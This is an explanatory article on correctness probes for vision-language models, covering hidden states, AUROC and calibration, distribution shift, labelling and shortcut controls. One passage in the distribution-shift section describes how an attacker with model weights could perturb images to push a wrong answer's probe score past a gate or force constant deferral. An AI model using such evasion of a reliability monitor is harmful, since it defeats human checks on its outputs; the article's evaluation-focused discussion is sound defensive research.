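# Correctness Probes in Vision-Language Models under Distribution Shift and Adversarial Images

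## Vision-language models, hidden states and correctness probes

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and some text, usually a question, and produces text in reply. People use VLMs to read documents, describe photographs and control software agents and robots. VLMs also make mistakes, and a wrong answer often looks just like a right one. A correctness probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a VLM computes while producing an answer to score how likely that answer is to be right. A good probe separates right answers from wrong ones well on questions like those in its training data. It is much less clear how reliable the score is when the data change or when someone deliberately alters an image.

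*Reading Between the Lines* (Yao, Kulshrestha et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that misreads a "50 mph" road sign as "60 mph". Nothing in the answer "60" shows that it is wrong. A system that acts on such answers therefore needs a gate, which is a rule that accepts an answer when its score reaches a threshold and otherwise defers, perhaps to the next camera frame, a stored map or the driver. The gate is useful only to the extent that the score separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

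### From image to hidden state

Most VLMs consist of a vision encoder, a connector and a language decoder. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes how these parts process an image in LLaVA, an early open-weight family that researchers still use heavily. LLaVA crops the image to a square, resizes it and cuts it into 576 patches. The vision encoder turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). The connector, a small network, then converts each vector to the length that the decoder uses for text tokens, which are words and word fragments. The model places the converted vectors, called visual tokens, before the question's tokens, and the decoder processes the whole sequence together.

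Models differ in how finely they divide an image. According to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), LLaVA-1.5 represents a 336×336 image as a 24×24 grid of visual tokens, while InternVL3.5 starts from 448×448 pixels but merges each 2×2 block, leaving a 16×16 grid. A distant sign that fills a twelfth of the image's width would span about two visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5 and little more than one in InternVL3.5. Yao and colleagues describe the connector as a bottleneck where small characters lose detail.

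Some newer models depart from this design. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that also takes features from three depths of the vision encoder and adds them inside the first three layers of the decoder. Encoder-free models drop the vision encoder and feed image patches to the decoder with little processing. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) found that the early layers of such a decoder take over the encoder's work. There is therefore little reason to expect the best place to attach a probe to be the same in different models.

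The decoder is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in one vector per token and outputs a revised vector for each, called a hidden state. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. With 576 visual tokens and a question of 20 tokens, it computes 596 × 32 = 19,072 hidden states before it produces the first token of its answer. The model uses the last layer's hidden state for the final token in the sequence to calculate a probability for every token that could come next, including "50" and "60". It picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats.

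### What a probe computes

Somebody building a probe first chooses which hidden state to use. That means choosing a layer and a position in the sequence, for example the last token, or an average over the tokens of the answer, as Yao and colleagues do. Call the resulting vector h. The simplest probe is

p = σ(w·h + b)

where w holds one weight for each number in h, the product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and b is a constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A sum of 2 gives p = 0.88, a sum of 0 gives 0.5 and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. For LLaVA-1.5-7B the probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers, against about seven billion in the model.

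To train it, the builder runs the VLM on many questions with known answers, saves h each time, and labels the model's answer y = 1 if it is right and y = 0 if it is wrong. A fitting procedure then looks for the w and b that give the lowest average of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

which penalises confident mistakes heavily. A score of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the answer was right and 2.30 if it was wrong. The VLM stays frozen throughout: its own weights do not change, so attaching the probe leaves its answers as they were. More elaborate probes replace the weighted sum with a small network, and Yao and colleagues also allow labels between 0 and 1 for partly correct answers.

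Studies differ in what y = 1 means, so anyone comparing them should check. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) uses the same kind of formula on text-only language models, but there y = 1 means a hallucinated answer rather than a correct one, so a high score predicts a hallucination.

Training a probe finds a direction in the space of hidden states that happened to separate right answers from wrong ones in the training data. The formula has no term for the sign or the road. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on three VLM families in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* and call them "correlational mechanisms, not truth oracles". Probing requires access to a model's internals, so most of the direct evidence concerns open-weight models, mainly ones with 2 to 12 billion parameters.

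Output confidence, the probability the model assigns to its answer, takes less computation than a probe and sometimes works well enough. But *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme failure on VQAv2, a benchmark of everyday questions about photographs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B assigned a confidence of about 0.999 to each of its 2,000 answers, but only 55.6% were correct. A gate that filters answers by this confidence would therefore accept or block all of them. Part of the effect may come from how the study combined token probabilities over very short answers, so this is probably not the typical case.

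Confidence can also fail to drop when the model has less evidence. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, cut the frames available to a video model from 18 to 6 and asked the same questions again. The model's median stated confidence was 0.9 both times.

Another method, called self-consistency, is to sample the model repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. Mann and colleagues found this signal useful, but ten samples take ten times the computation, and a car approaching a sign may not have time for that. A probe needs only the pass that the model already makes to produce its answer.

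### Three ways a score can stay valid

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a probe scores five readings of road signs. The three correct readings get 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the two wrong ones get 0.7 and 0.3. That makes six pairs of one correct and one wrong reading. A pair is in the right order if the correct reading has the higher score. This is true of every pair except 0.4 and 0.7, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

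AUROC measures only ranking, that is, whether right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. When people say that a probe "remains valid" on new data, they may mean that this ranking still holds. They may also mean that the probabilities are still calibrated, so that about 80% of all answers scored 0.8 are right, or that a threshold chosen earlier still keeps the error rate down to its intended level. A probe can keep some of these properties while losing others, as the five sign readings show.

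Suppose that on a new camera every score s becomes (1 + s)/2. The correct readings now score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and the wrong ones 0.85 and 0.65. The order has not changed, so AUROC is still 0.83. *proxymate* (2026) proves that no strictly increasing transformation of the scores can change AUROC. But the average score has risen from 0.62, close to the 60% of readings that are correct, to 0.81. A gate set at 0.6 previously rejected one of the two wrong readings, and it now accepts both.

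Conversely, a score can have accurate probabilities but be useless for ranking. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) compared two confidence signals on the same answers from one VLM. The confidence that the model stated in words had a calibration error (the average gap between claimed and actual accuracy) of only 0.011, but its AUROC was 0.56. An internal signal had a larger calibration error, 0.053, but an AUROC of 0.95. This is possible because a model that is right 90% of the time and always reports about 0.9 is well calibrated, even though it gives right and wrong answers the same score. The internal signal is clearly better for a gate, because a monotone correction can fix its probabilities but can't improve the stated confidence's ranking.

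Even when the camera works properly and the probe ranks answers as well as before, a change in how often the model errs can raise the share of wrong answers that a fixed threshold lets through. Suppose the sign reader is right 80% of the time by day and 50% at night, and the gate accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones in both conditions. Out of 1,000 daytime answers, it accepts 720 right and 40 wrong, so about 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. Out of 1,000 nighttime answers, it accepts 450 right and 100 wrong, so about 18% are wrong. If the score distributions for right answers and for wrong answers both stay the same, AUROC does not change. The scores are no longer calibrated, though, because a score of 0.8 that correctly indicated an 80% chance of being right by day corresponds to only a 50% chance at night.

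*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) examines how AUROC and calibration change under distribution shift in medical prediction models. AUROC depends on how scores are distributed among the right answers and among the wrong ones, whereas calibration depends on the share of right answers at each score. When only the overall error rate changes, AUROC stays the same but calibration fails. When only the mix of inputs changes, and each input keeps its chance of a right answer, a perfectly calibrated score stays calibrated but its AUROC can rise or fall. A lower AUROC on a new dataset may therefore mean only that the dataset has more borderline cases. Van Amsterdam also concludes that if neither measure changes, the new data were probably not very different from the old.

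Thresholds also seem fragile in practice. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested probes on models that control robots. One standard way of setting the threshold kept false alarms within the target in 57–71% of runs on familiar tasks, but in at most 21% of runs on unfamiliar ones.

### Distribution shift and adversarial images

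Distribution shift is any difference between the data a probe was trained on and the data it is used on. The images may be new, as when a probe trained on signs in dry weather is used on signs in rain or with foreign lettering. The questions or the task may be new, such as reading receipts or counting cars. The model's error rate may change. The link between hidden state and correctness may also change, so that a hidden state that used to go with right answers now goes with wrong ones. Real shifts usually combine these changes. For example, rain changes the images and raises the error rate, and it may change the link too.

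A changed link is the most damaging because it can spoil the ranking itself, which a new threshold or recalibrated probabilities will do little to fix. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in text-only language models in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. They tested probes on data increasingly different from the training set, from a new dataset up to a different task, and some performed worse than chance. Yet linear probes trained and tested within each dataset could still do well. The hidden states apparently still contained information about correctness, but in a different direction from the one the old probe had learned. A failed transfer is thus weak evidence that the hidden states no longer contain this information. A milder possibility is that the link has not changed and the fitted w was only ever a good approximation near the training data.

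An adversarial perturbation differs from all of these cases because someone selects the change to defeat the monitor. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) describes it as an imperceptible change to an image's pixels, within a fixed bound, that flips a model's output toward a target the attacker chooses. The attacker can also target the probe's score. They could leave the wrong reading "60" in place and push its score above the threshold, or leave a correct "50" in place and push its score down until the car defers at every sign. Such a change has to pass through the vision encoder, the connector and part of the decoder to reach the hidden state that the probe uses, but an attacker who has the weights can search for one that does.

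Testing a probe on ten thousand photographs taken in the rain gives a fair estimate of how it performs in similar rain. The test doesn't show how much worse the probe could do on adversarial images, which are found by deliberate search. If a search finds no image that makes the probe fail, a stronger search still might.

The "Adversarial" version of the POPE benchmark, one of three, uses difficult questions about ordinary photographs, not images altered by an attacker. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE, which consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of them about absent objects. In the Adversarial version, the absent objects are those that most often occur with the objects in the picture, so a photograph of a dining table with no chair will tend to produce a question about a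 chair. These questions are hard because VLMs tend to invent objects that often accompany the ones present. In four models from 2023, on average 56–66% of the objects invented in dining-table images were among the ten that most often accompany a dining table. Mann and colleagues ran their main comparison on this version of POPE, and their best probes exceeded an AUROC of 0.95 for two of the three model families. Because the images were unaltered, this result doesn't show how the same probes would perform against an attacker.

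## Training a probe and measuring it on familiar data

Mann and colleagues reached AUROCs above 0.95 on POPE. Those scores depend on choices that anyone training a probe has to make: how to label the answers, which hidden state to use, what kind of classifier to fit and how to divide the data. Some of these choices matter much more than others. In one VLM, moving the probe to a different token raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.93. Replacing a linear probe with a small network may change the AUROC by only 0.002.

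### Labelling the answers

When the answer is "yes", "no" or a number, a short program can compare it with the reference answer. Free-form answers need a judge that recognises paraphrases. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4 to label the answers of eight VLMs. Under the paper's lenient instructions, GPT-4 was to flag an answer as a hallucination only if it mentioned something absent from the image, contradicted the reference or was completely wrong. Three people also labelled 200 answers, and GPT-4 matched their consensus on 97% of them.

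That is good agreement, but only about 11% of the answers in the study were hallucinations. If 3% of the labels are wrong, 10,000 answers would include 300 wrong labels and roughly 1,100 hallucinations. In the worst case, all 300 would be good answers that GPT-4 wrongly flagged, and more than a quarter of the hallucination labels would be false.

Labels produced by fixed rules can also be wrong. *CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) trained probes to detect objects that a VLM mentions in a caption but that are not in the image. The standard script for this task, CHAIR, looks up the caption's words in a fixed list of objects. It counted 440 hallucinated objects in Qwen3-VL-8B's captions, but 127 of these were miscounts, such as the colour orange, the word "seated" (counted as a seat) and the dog in "no dog". A probe trained on such labels may partly learn to repeat these errors, for example by flagging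 the word "orange".

Wang and Lai also trained a probe without human labels. They computed four warning signs of hallucination from the hidden states, one of which was how little the hidden state changed when they replaced the image with a plain grey one. They then ranked all object mentions by the four signs together, labelled the riskiest 12.5% as hallucinated and the safest 50% as real, and trained a linear probe on these provisional labels, revising the labels over ten rounds. The probe reached 90–94% of the performance of a linear probe trained on real labels. That seems good enough for a first version when labels are expensive, though measuring the probe's performance still requires some real labels.

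The labelled answers should also be the model's own, not true and false answers that a dataset supplies for the model to read. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, studied text-only models on such supplied pairs and ran a small pilot to test whether the results carried over to model-written answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, their best probe for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached an AUROC of 0.943 on the pairs. When they applied the direction separating true from false answers in the pairs to answers the model had written, the AUROC was 0.477, about the same as guessing.

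### Before or after the answer

A probe can use a hidden state from before the model starts its answer. Kogilathota and colleagues tested this on 10,000 questions from six benchmarks. They trained separate probes on the vision encoder's average output, the decoder's hidden state at the last visual token, and its hidden state at the last question token. The question token worked best, with an average AUROC of 0.87 at the decoder's final layer, while the other two each averaged 0.69. FastVLM-7B was the one exception, with 0.61 at the question token and 0.70 at the visual token.

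A probe on the vision encoder's output does worse, as expected, because the encoder processes the image without the question. The probe has to give "Is there a sign?" and "What is the speed limit?" the same score when both are about the same photograph. The probe still reached 0.79 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, presumably because some kinds of image tend to come with harder questions.

Differences in difficulty between types of question can inflate a probe's AUROC. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 easy questions correctly and 50 of 100 hard ones. A score that only separates the easy questions from the hard ones has an AUROC of 0.78, even though it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within either group. Something like this may have happened in HALP, where the average AUROC in each of the eight subject areas was below the overall 0.87. It was 0.86 for attribute recognition, 0.69 for questions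 about knowledge and identity, and 0.46 for video and the order of events (though that area had only 170 questions). Papers that report a probe's AUROC on a mixed test should therefore also report it for each question type.

An early score lets a system decline a question, or pass it to a stronger model, before generating an answer. Kogilathota and colleagues measured 10–15 milliseconds for the probe, less than 1% of the time needed to generate a 100-token reply. A model that reads road signs would save little time this way, since its answer is only a token or two long. An early score also can't depend on which answer the model later gives. If the model samples "50" on one run and "60" on the next, both answers get the same score.

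Using several tokens of the answer can improve detection. *MTRE* (2025) describes a detector that combines the logits (the raw scores behind the next-token probabilities) for the first ten tokens. Its AUROC was 9.4 points higher than that of a single-token baseline. Hidden-state probes may not gain as much, but the result suggests that the first token alone lacks much of the useful information in longer answers. One score for a whole caption is too coarse when the caption names many objects, so Wang and Lai take the hidden state at the first token of each object's name.

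### Choosing a layer

Researchers disagree about which layer is best to probe. Mann and colleagues recommend starting near the end of the decoder, at layer 31 in LLaVA-1.5-7B (the last of its 32 layers, counting from 0), layer 15 of 18 in PaliGemma-3B and layer 25 of 28 in Qwen2-VL-7B. Wang and Lai's probes worked best at 40–60% of the depth in all four VLMs they tested, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, where that range is roughly layers 13 to 19. Yao and colleagues, who probed VLMs reading text in scenes, also found the best signals in intermediate layers.

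I'd be wrong to treat these as flat contradictions, since the probes do different jobs.

A POPE probe predicts whether the model's upcoming "yes" or "no" is correct, and the model selects that word in its late layers. Mann and colleagues converted each layer's hidden state into scores for possible answers and measured how far the correct answer's score exceeded that of the strongest alternative. In LLaVA the difference was largest at layer 31. Wang and Lai's probe instead predicts whether an object is in the image, and they cite earlier work that places object-level visual information in the middle layers. Late hidden states also contain more information about the upcoming word, so if "yes" is wrong more often than "no", a late-layer probe can score well just by detecting which word is coming.

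HALP's results fall in between. At the question token, the best of the five tested depths was halfway through the model for two models, three-quarters of the way for four, the final layer for Gemma-3-12B and the first layer for FastVLM-7B. Most of the improvement came early. For LLaVA-Next-8B, the AUROC rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.85 a quarter of the way through, then stayed between 0.90 and 0.91 from the middle to the end. Trying a handful of layers from the middle onwards is probably enough.

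Researchers have to choose the probe's layer on validation data, because the highest of many noisy AUROCs tends to be an overestimate. Mann and colleagues chose the layer on a validation set and used the test set only once. Kogilathota and colleagues describe an 80/20 split into training and validation data, with no separate test set, so their best-layer figures are probably slightly optimistic. Averaging probes from several layers makes the choice of layer less important. In Lee and colleagues' work on text-only models, averaging five probes from well-performing layers gave an AUROC of 0.954, compared with 0.952 for the best single layer.

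### Linear or multilayer

Kogilathota and colleagues used a network with layers of 512, 256 and 128 units. For a hidden state the size of LLaVA's, this network has about 2.3 million parameters, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe. Lee and colleagues ran the most careful test of whether such extra capacity helps. They compared probes on three text-only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using three sets of paired examples.

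They first calculated the average hidden state for true answers, μ₀, and for hallucinated ones, μ₁. The difference,

δ = μ₁ − μ₀

is the "mean shift" of their title. Scoring each answer by h·δ alone gave an AUROC of 0.834. When they removed this one direction from the hidden states, a linear probe fell to 0.499.

The direction δ is not the best one for a linear probe, because the numbers in a hidden state vary together for reasons that have nothing to do with truth. The classical correction is

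w = Σ⁻¹δ

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together within each group of answers. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions with a lot of irrelevant variation. But Σ has millions of entries, and a few thousand examples can't pin them down. A version that pulls the estimate of Σ towards a simpler matrix reached 0.920, and logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights reached 0.952. A network with 256 hidden units came within 0.002 of the logistic regression on every model and dataset, and none of twelve more elaborate designs beat it.

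The regularization penalty mattered more than the type of probe. On instruction-tuned versions of the models, a stronger penalty raised the AUROC of the same linear probe from 0.935 to 0.957. Without any penalty, a linear probe with 4,096 weights can almost always separate 600 training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random.

These results come from text models given ready-made answers. Lee and colleagues note that other researchers found small networks better than linear probes when applied to individual tokens in free-form text. For a VLM, it seems sensible to start with a penalised linear probe and switch to a network only if the network does better on held-out data.

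It is less clear what the POPE results show about linear probes. Mann and colleagues describe their probe as linear and report an AUROC of 0.956 for LLaVA's best layer. They also report only 0.620 for a linear probe on the last layer, the layer they recommend, and do not explain the difference. A companion paper, *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), gives the same 0.956 but describes a multilayer probe. If the 0.956 came from a multilayer probe, a linear probe on the same hidden states could do much worse.

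### Class weights and splits

Right answers usually outnumber wrong ones, so the average training loss mostly reflects the right ones. Class weighting corrects for this. With 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, for example, each wrong answer counts nine times, so both groups have the same total weight. Wang and Lai use this kind of weighting.

Weighting often has little effect on the ranking of answers, and therefore on AUROC, but it changes what the scores mean. In this example, it divides the odds of a right answer by nine. An answer with a 90% chance of being right has odds of 9 to 1, which become 1 to 1, so an otherwise well-calibrated probe would give it a score of 0.5. This doesn't matter in Wang and Lai's system, which uses only the rank of each score. To get probabilities, a builder has to multiply the odds by nine or recalibrate the scores on unweighted data.

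The split between training and test data can distort AUROC. Benchmarks often ask several questions about one image, and a model that misreads a dark or cluttered photograph may get several of them wrong. If some of those questions are in the training set and others are in the test set, the probe can score well by recognising the photograph. HALP takes 3,926 of its questions from AMBER, which has 1,004 images, so each image appears about four times on average. If a test question shares its image with three others, a random 80/20 split has a 99% chance of putting at least one of those three in the training set.

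The remedy is to assign whole images, not individual questions, to each set. Before drawing their 500 test images from COCO, a large public image collection, Wang and Lai removed every image they had used in development. Kogilathota and colleagues and Mann and colleagues describe stratified splits, which keep the mix of labels or question types similar across sets, but neither group mentions separating images. Their AUROCs may therefore be somewhat too high. Combined benchmarks also need a check for shared images, since POPE and VQAv2 both use photographs from COCO.

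### Results on POPE and other benchmarks

Mann and colleagues tested the common belief that a VLM's answer is more trustworthy when the model's attention, the weight it places on each part of the image, is sharply focused. Across 3,090 questions, they found almost no correlation (0.001) between correctness and the number of separate areas of focus. Even a network trained on LLaVA's attention from all 32 layers reached an AUROC of only 0.725.

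They then compared other reliability signals on 1,000 questions from the Adversarial version of POPE, using 60% of the data for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The AUROCs were:

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5-7B | PaliGemma-3B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Output confidence | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Self-consistency (10 samples) | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Hidden-state probe (best layer) | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

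The probe predicts correctness far better than output confidence does for all three models. It also beats self-consistency for LLaVA and Qwen2-VL with about a tenth of the computation, but self-consistency is better for PaliGemma. Mann and colleagues suggest that this is because PaliGemma combines image and text earlier and has fewer layers, which leaves right and wrong answers less clearly separated in its late layers.

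Mann and colleagues also disabled the five neurons in LLaVA's layer 31 that carried the most weight in a probe. LLaVA's accuracy on 200 questions fell from 54.5% to 52.5%, while disabling five random neurons did not change it. They take this as evidence that the probe had found a small circuit that the model uses, but a drop of four correct answers is weak support for that conclusion.

The probe's advantage is much smaller outside POPE. Mann and colleagues report that it beat output confidence in only 7 of 12 comparisons between models and tasks. The companion paper by Mann and colleagues gives AUROCs for VQAv2 and for TextVQA, a benchmark of questions about text in photographs:

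| Model | VQAv2, confidence | VQAv2, probe | TextVQA, confidence | TextVQA, probe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.559 | 0.745 | 0.563 | 0.721 |
| PaliGemma-3B | 0.892 | 0.795 | 0.859 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.892 | 0.778 | 0.774 | 0.852 |

The probe wins three of these six comparisons. With its three wins on POPE and at least two on LLaVA-Bench, a set of 90 open-ended questions, the total is at least eight wins out of twelve, not seven. The companion paper also lists identical probe AUROCs for POPE and LLaVA-Bench, which is very unlikely for such different tests and suggests a copying error. The exact figures therefore deserve some caution. It is still plausible that a probe helps most where output confidence is nearly useless, and that it can do worse than confidence where confidence already works well.

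Neither paper makes clear whether these were new probes or the POPE probe applied to other data. Mann and colleagues describe the results as "generalization across benchmarks", which suggests that they reused the POPE probe. But they also state that all their AUROCs come from held-out 20% test splits, which suggests that they split each benchmark and trained a new probe on it. The second reading seems more likely. If it is correct, the results show that the training method works on several benchmarks, but not that a probe trained on one works on another. Mann and colleagues tested no adversarial images.

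Neither signal is always better, so a builder can combine them. *HARMONY* (Mushtaq, 2025) fed both hidden states and output probabilities to a small transformer and improved AUROC by up to 4% over existing methods on two visual question-answering datasets. Wang and Lai combined their probe with a follow-up question to the model, "Is there a *X* in this image?" The model's probability of answering "yes" had an AUROC of 0.90–0.95 without any training, and adding the probe raised this to 0.92–0.96. A new probe should therefore have to outperform a simple follow-up question as well as output confidence.

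### The 0.90 rule

For monitoring whether objects are present, Mann and colleagues recommend a hidden-state probe if its validation AUROC is at least 0.90, and self-consistency otherwise. On their own POPE results, this rule selects the better signal for each of the three models. They do not derive the 0.90 cutoff, and any value between 0.74 and 0.95 would have led to the same three choices.

A validation AUROC can also be imprecise. Qwen2-VL answered 87.4% of the POPE questions correctly, so a validation set of 200 questions would contain only about 25 wrong answers. For a measured AUROC of 0.90, a standard approximation then gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.85 to 0.95. The estimate would be even less precise on LLaVA-Bench, where a validation set of 20% of the 90 questions has only 18. A builder who wants to apply the rule should collect more wrong answers first, and could require the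 lower end of the interval to exceed the AUROC of self-consistency on the same questions.

A larger validation set from the same benchmark would narrow the interval, but it wouldn't measure how well the probe ranks answers on new kinds of images or questions. A probe could score 0.95 on POPE's household objects and 0.60 on road signs at night, and it would still pass the rule. To detect such a drop, the builder needs labelled answers about images from the roads where the car will drive.

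## Checking whether the probe reads correctness or a shortcut

A probe that scores 0.95 on household objects and 0.60 on road signs at night may have learned a shortcut, a feature that accompanies right answers in the training data but has little to do with why they are right. For example, if most of a model's wrong answers are "yes", a probe can do well using only the answer word, by scoring every "no" above every "yes".

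The type of question can also serve as a shortcut, as it may have in HALP. The object's name can too: if the model often hallucinates chairs, the probe can give every answer about chairs a low score. In long captions, VLMs tend to hallucinate objects towards the end, so a word's position partly predicts whether the object is really in the image.

A shortcut works only while the association it relies on holds. A model that wrongly reports chairs in kitchens might miss small signs at night, and most of its wrong answers would then be "no". The probe that favours "no" would give those wrong answers its highest scores. A held-out test set from the original benchmark can't reveal this, because it contains the same association. The builder has to look for shortcuts directly, mostly by checking how well correctness can be predicted without the relevant evidence.

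### Predicting correctness from the answer alone

The easiest control to run uses only the text of the answer, without the hidden states. The builder finds the share of times each answer was right in one dataset, then uses that share as the answer's score in another. If "no" was right 91% of the time and "yes" 34%, every "no" scores 0.91 and every "yes" 0.34. The AUROC of these scores measures the answer prior, which is how well the answer text alone predicts correctness.

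*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi et al., 2026) measured the answer prior, the AUROC from the answer text alone, for four VLMs with 2 to 12 billion parameters, using 500 right and 500 wrong answers from each model on each benchmark. It was 0.50–0.60 on POPE, 0.62–0.65 on VQAv2 and 0.64–0.68 on GQA, another set of questions about photographs. A probe has to beat these figures rather than the chance level of 0.5. Both hidden-state probes in the study did, with AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.85. Output confidence sometimes did not. For Gemma-3-12B on GQA, its AUROC was 0.571, compared with 0.660 for the answer text alone.

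The counts behind the answer prior must come from data separate from the test set. For InternVL3.5-2B on GQA, the answer prior scored 0.642 with separate data and 0.821 when the same 1,000 answers supplied both the counts and the test. Reusing the answers inflates the score because an answer that occurs only once has a share correct of either 0% or 100%, which always matches its own label.

Longer answers rarely repeat word for word, so the control has to use features such as length and format. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small text-only models to write out the conclusions of logical arguments, and had two other language models mark the results. For a model with 4 billion parameters, ten features of the visible text predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, against 0.818 for a hidden-state probe. The text features did well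 because the models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to recognise without looking inside the model. I expect the same from a VLM whose bad descriptions are unusually short.

### Pairs that share an answer

Even a probe that beats the answer prior may owe most of its AUROC to it. To find out how much, the builder can split the AUROC into two parts. AUROC is an average over all pairs of one right and one wrong answer, with ties counting as half. Some of these pairs contain the same answer twice, such as a correct "yes" about one photograph and a wrong "yes" about another. Let w be the share of such pairs, A_same the AUROC on them and A_cross the AUROC on the remaining pairs. An average over all pairs is the weighted average of the two parts, so

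A = w·A_same + (1 − w)·A_cross

Khanmohammadi and colleagues developed this split to analyse adversarial images, but it is exact for any score on any data.

Suppose a VLM gives 100 right answers, 50 "yes" and 50 "no", and 100 wrong ones, 95 "yes" and 5 "no". There are 10,000 pairs. In 50 × 95 + 50 × 5 = 5,000 of them the answers match, so w = 0.5. Now take a probe that scores every "no" above every "yes" and is barely better than guessing among answers with the same word, with A_same = 0.55. Of the 5,000 pairs with different answers, 50 × 95 = 4,750 put a right "no" against a wrong "yes", and the probe ranks all of these correctly. A_cross is therefore 0.95, and

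A = 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.75

The probe's AUROC of 0.75 is only slightly above the 0.725 that the answer word alone would give. If the errors reverse, so that 95 of the 100 wrong answers are "no", A_cross falls to 0.05 and the probe's AUROC falls to 0.30.

The split also gives an upper limit on the AUROC that the answer word alone can produce. A score that depends only on the answer has A_same = 0.5, because pairs with the same answer always tie, so its AUROC can't exceed 1 − w/2. On a yes/no task with w = 0.5, that limit is 0.75. On POPE, Mann and colleagues' probe for Qwen2-VL-7B had an AUROC of 0.971, and the model answered 87.4% of the questions correctly. If half the questions were about absent objects, as in POPE as a whole, w was between 0.50 and 0.57. Even with a perfect A_cross, A_same must then have been at least 0.94. This figure is rough because the test set has so few wrong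 answers, but the answer word can't be the main explanation for the high AUROC.

Open-ended questions offer much less protection. In the data of Khanmohammadi and colleagues, w was 24–53% on POPE but only 3–7% on GQA and 4–5% on VQAv2. With w = 0.04, a score that depends only on the answer could in principle reach 0.98, even though it cannot separate matching answers. Papers on such benchmarks should therefore report A_same separately. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did, and its average over all models and benchmarks was about 0.80 for both hidden-state probes, 0.70 for output confidence and 0.515 for a control that used random directions in the hidden state. On unaltered images, the hidden-state probes therefore captured a good deal more than the answer. They could still have used the question, since a model may answer "yes" to both easy and hard questions.

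### Removing or swapping the image

The next control removes the image but keeps the question and the answer. It can use a text classifier, which takes little compute. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained a version without images, and it performed worse than the answer prior.

A more demanding version uses the VLM itself. The builder gives it the question, the answer it originally produced and a plain grey image, then trains a new probe on the resulting hidden states with the original correctness labels. Reusing the old probe would be less informative, since it might fail only because it wasn't trained on grey images. A photograph from another question can replace the grey image and gives more ordinary hidden states. If the new probe does nearly as well as the original, most of the signal came from the text. If it does much worse, the signal depended on the original image, though perhaps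 only as a clue to how hard the question was.

Villuri and colleagues ran the equivalent test on a text-only model that judged whether a conclusion followed from some premises, which correspond to the image in a vision-language model. A probe for whether the conclusion was valid had an AUROC of 0.962. It still reached 0.817 with the premises removed and 0.828 with premises from another argument. Much of the signal apparently came from how plausible the conclusion sounded.

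These averages combine very different results for different types of error. The probe without premises scored 0.933 when the false conclusion was a simple negation, but only 0.592 when it used the same words with the roles swapped. The full probe still scored 0.915 on the swapped conclusions. To find out whether a VLM probe uses the image, builders should therefore look at its results on questions that can be answered only from the image.

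Standard benchmarks contain fewer questions that require the image than one might think. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, blurred images in seven steps, until even outlines disappeared. On RePOPE, a relabelled version of POPE, about half the answers stayed the same at every step, and more than 90% of those were correct. On such questions, a probe could rely on a text-based shortcut without losing accuracy.

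The same study also used edited pictures, such as an ostrich with three legs, that would make a much harder test for a correctness probe. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the 197 original pictures. For 131 of those, it gave the same answer for the edited picture, where that answer was wrong. These 131 pairs have the same question and answer, and differ only in the image and whether the answer is correct. Any score based on text alone would get exactly 0.5 on them.

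### Shuffling the labels

Another common control is to retrain the probe on randomly shuffled labels. Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, did this for probes on six VLMs and got average AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. A clearly higher figure would point to a fault in the evaluation, such as choosing the layer on the test data. Some papers report the gap between the probe's performance on real and shuffled labels as its selectivity. In *Cosine Misleads* (2026), which probed VLMs for the letter of the correct option, selectivity was above 25 percentage points at the token where the model produces its answer and below 10 at an earlier position.

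Shuffling all the labels does not detect shortcuts, because it breaks the link between the label and the answer word along with every other link. A probe that had learned only to favour the answer "no" would still pass.

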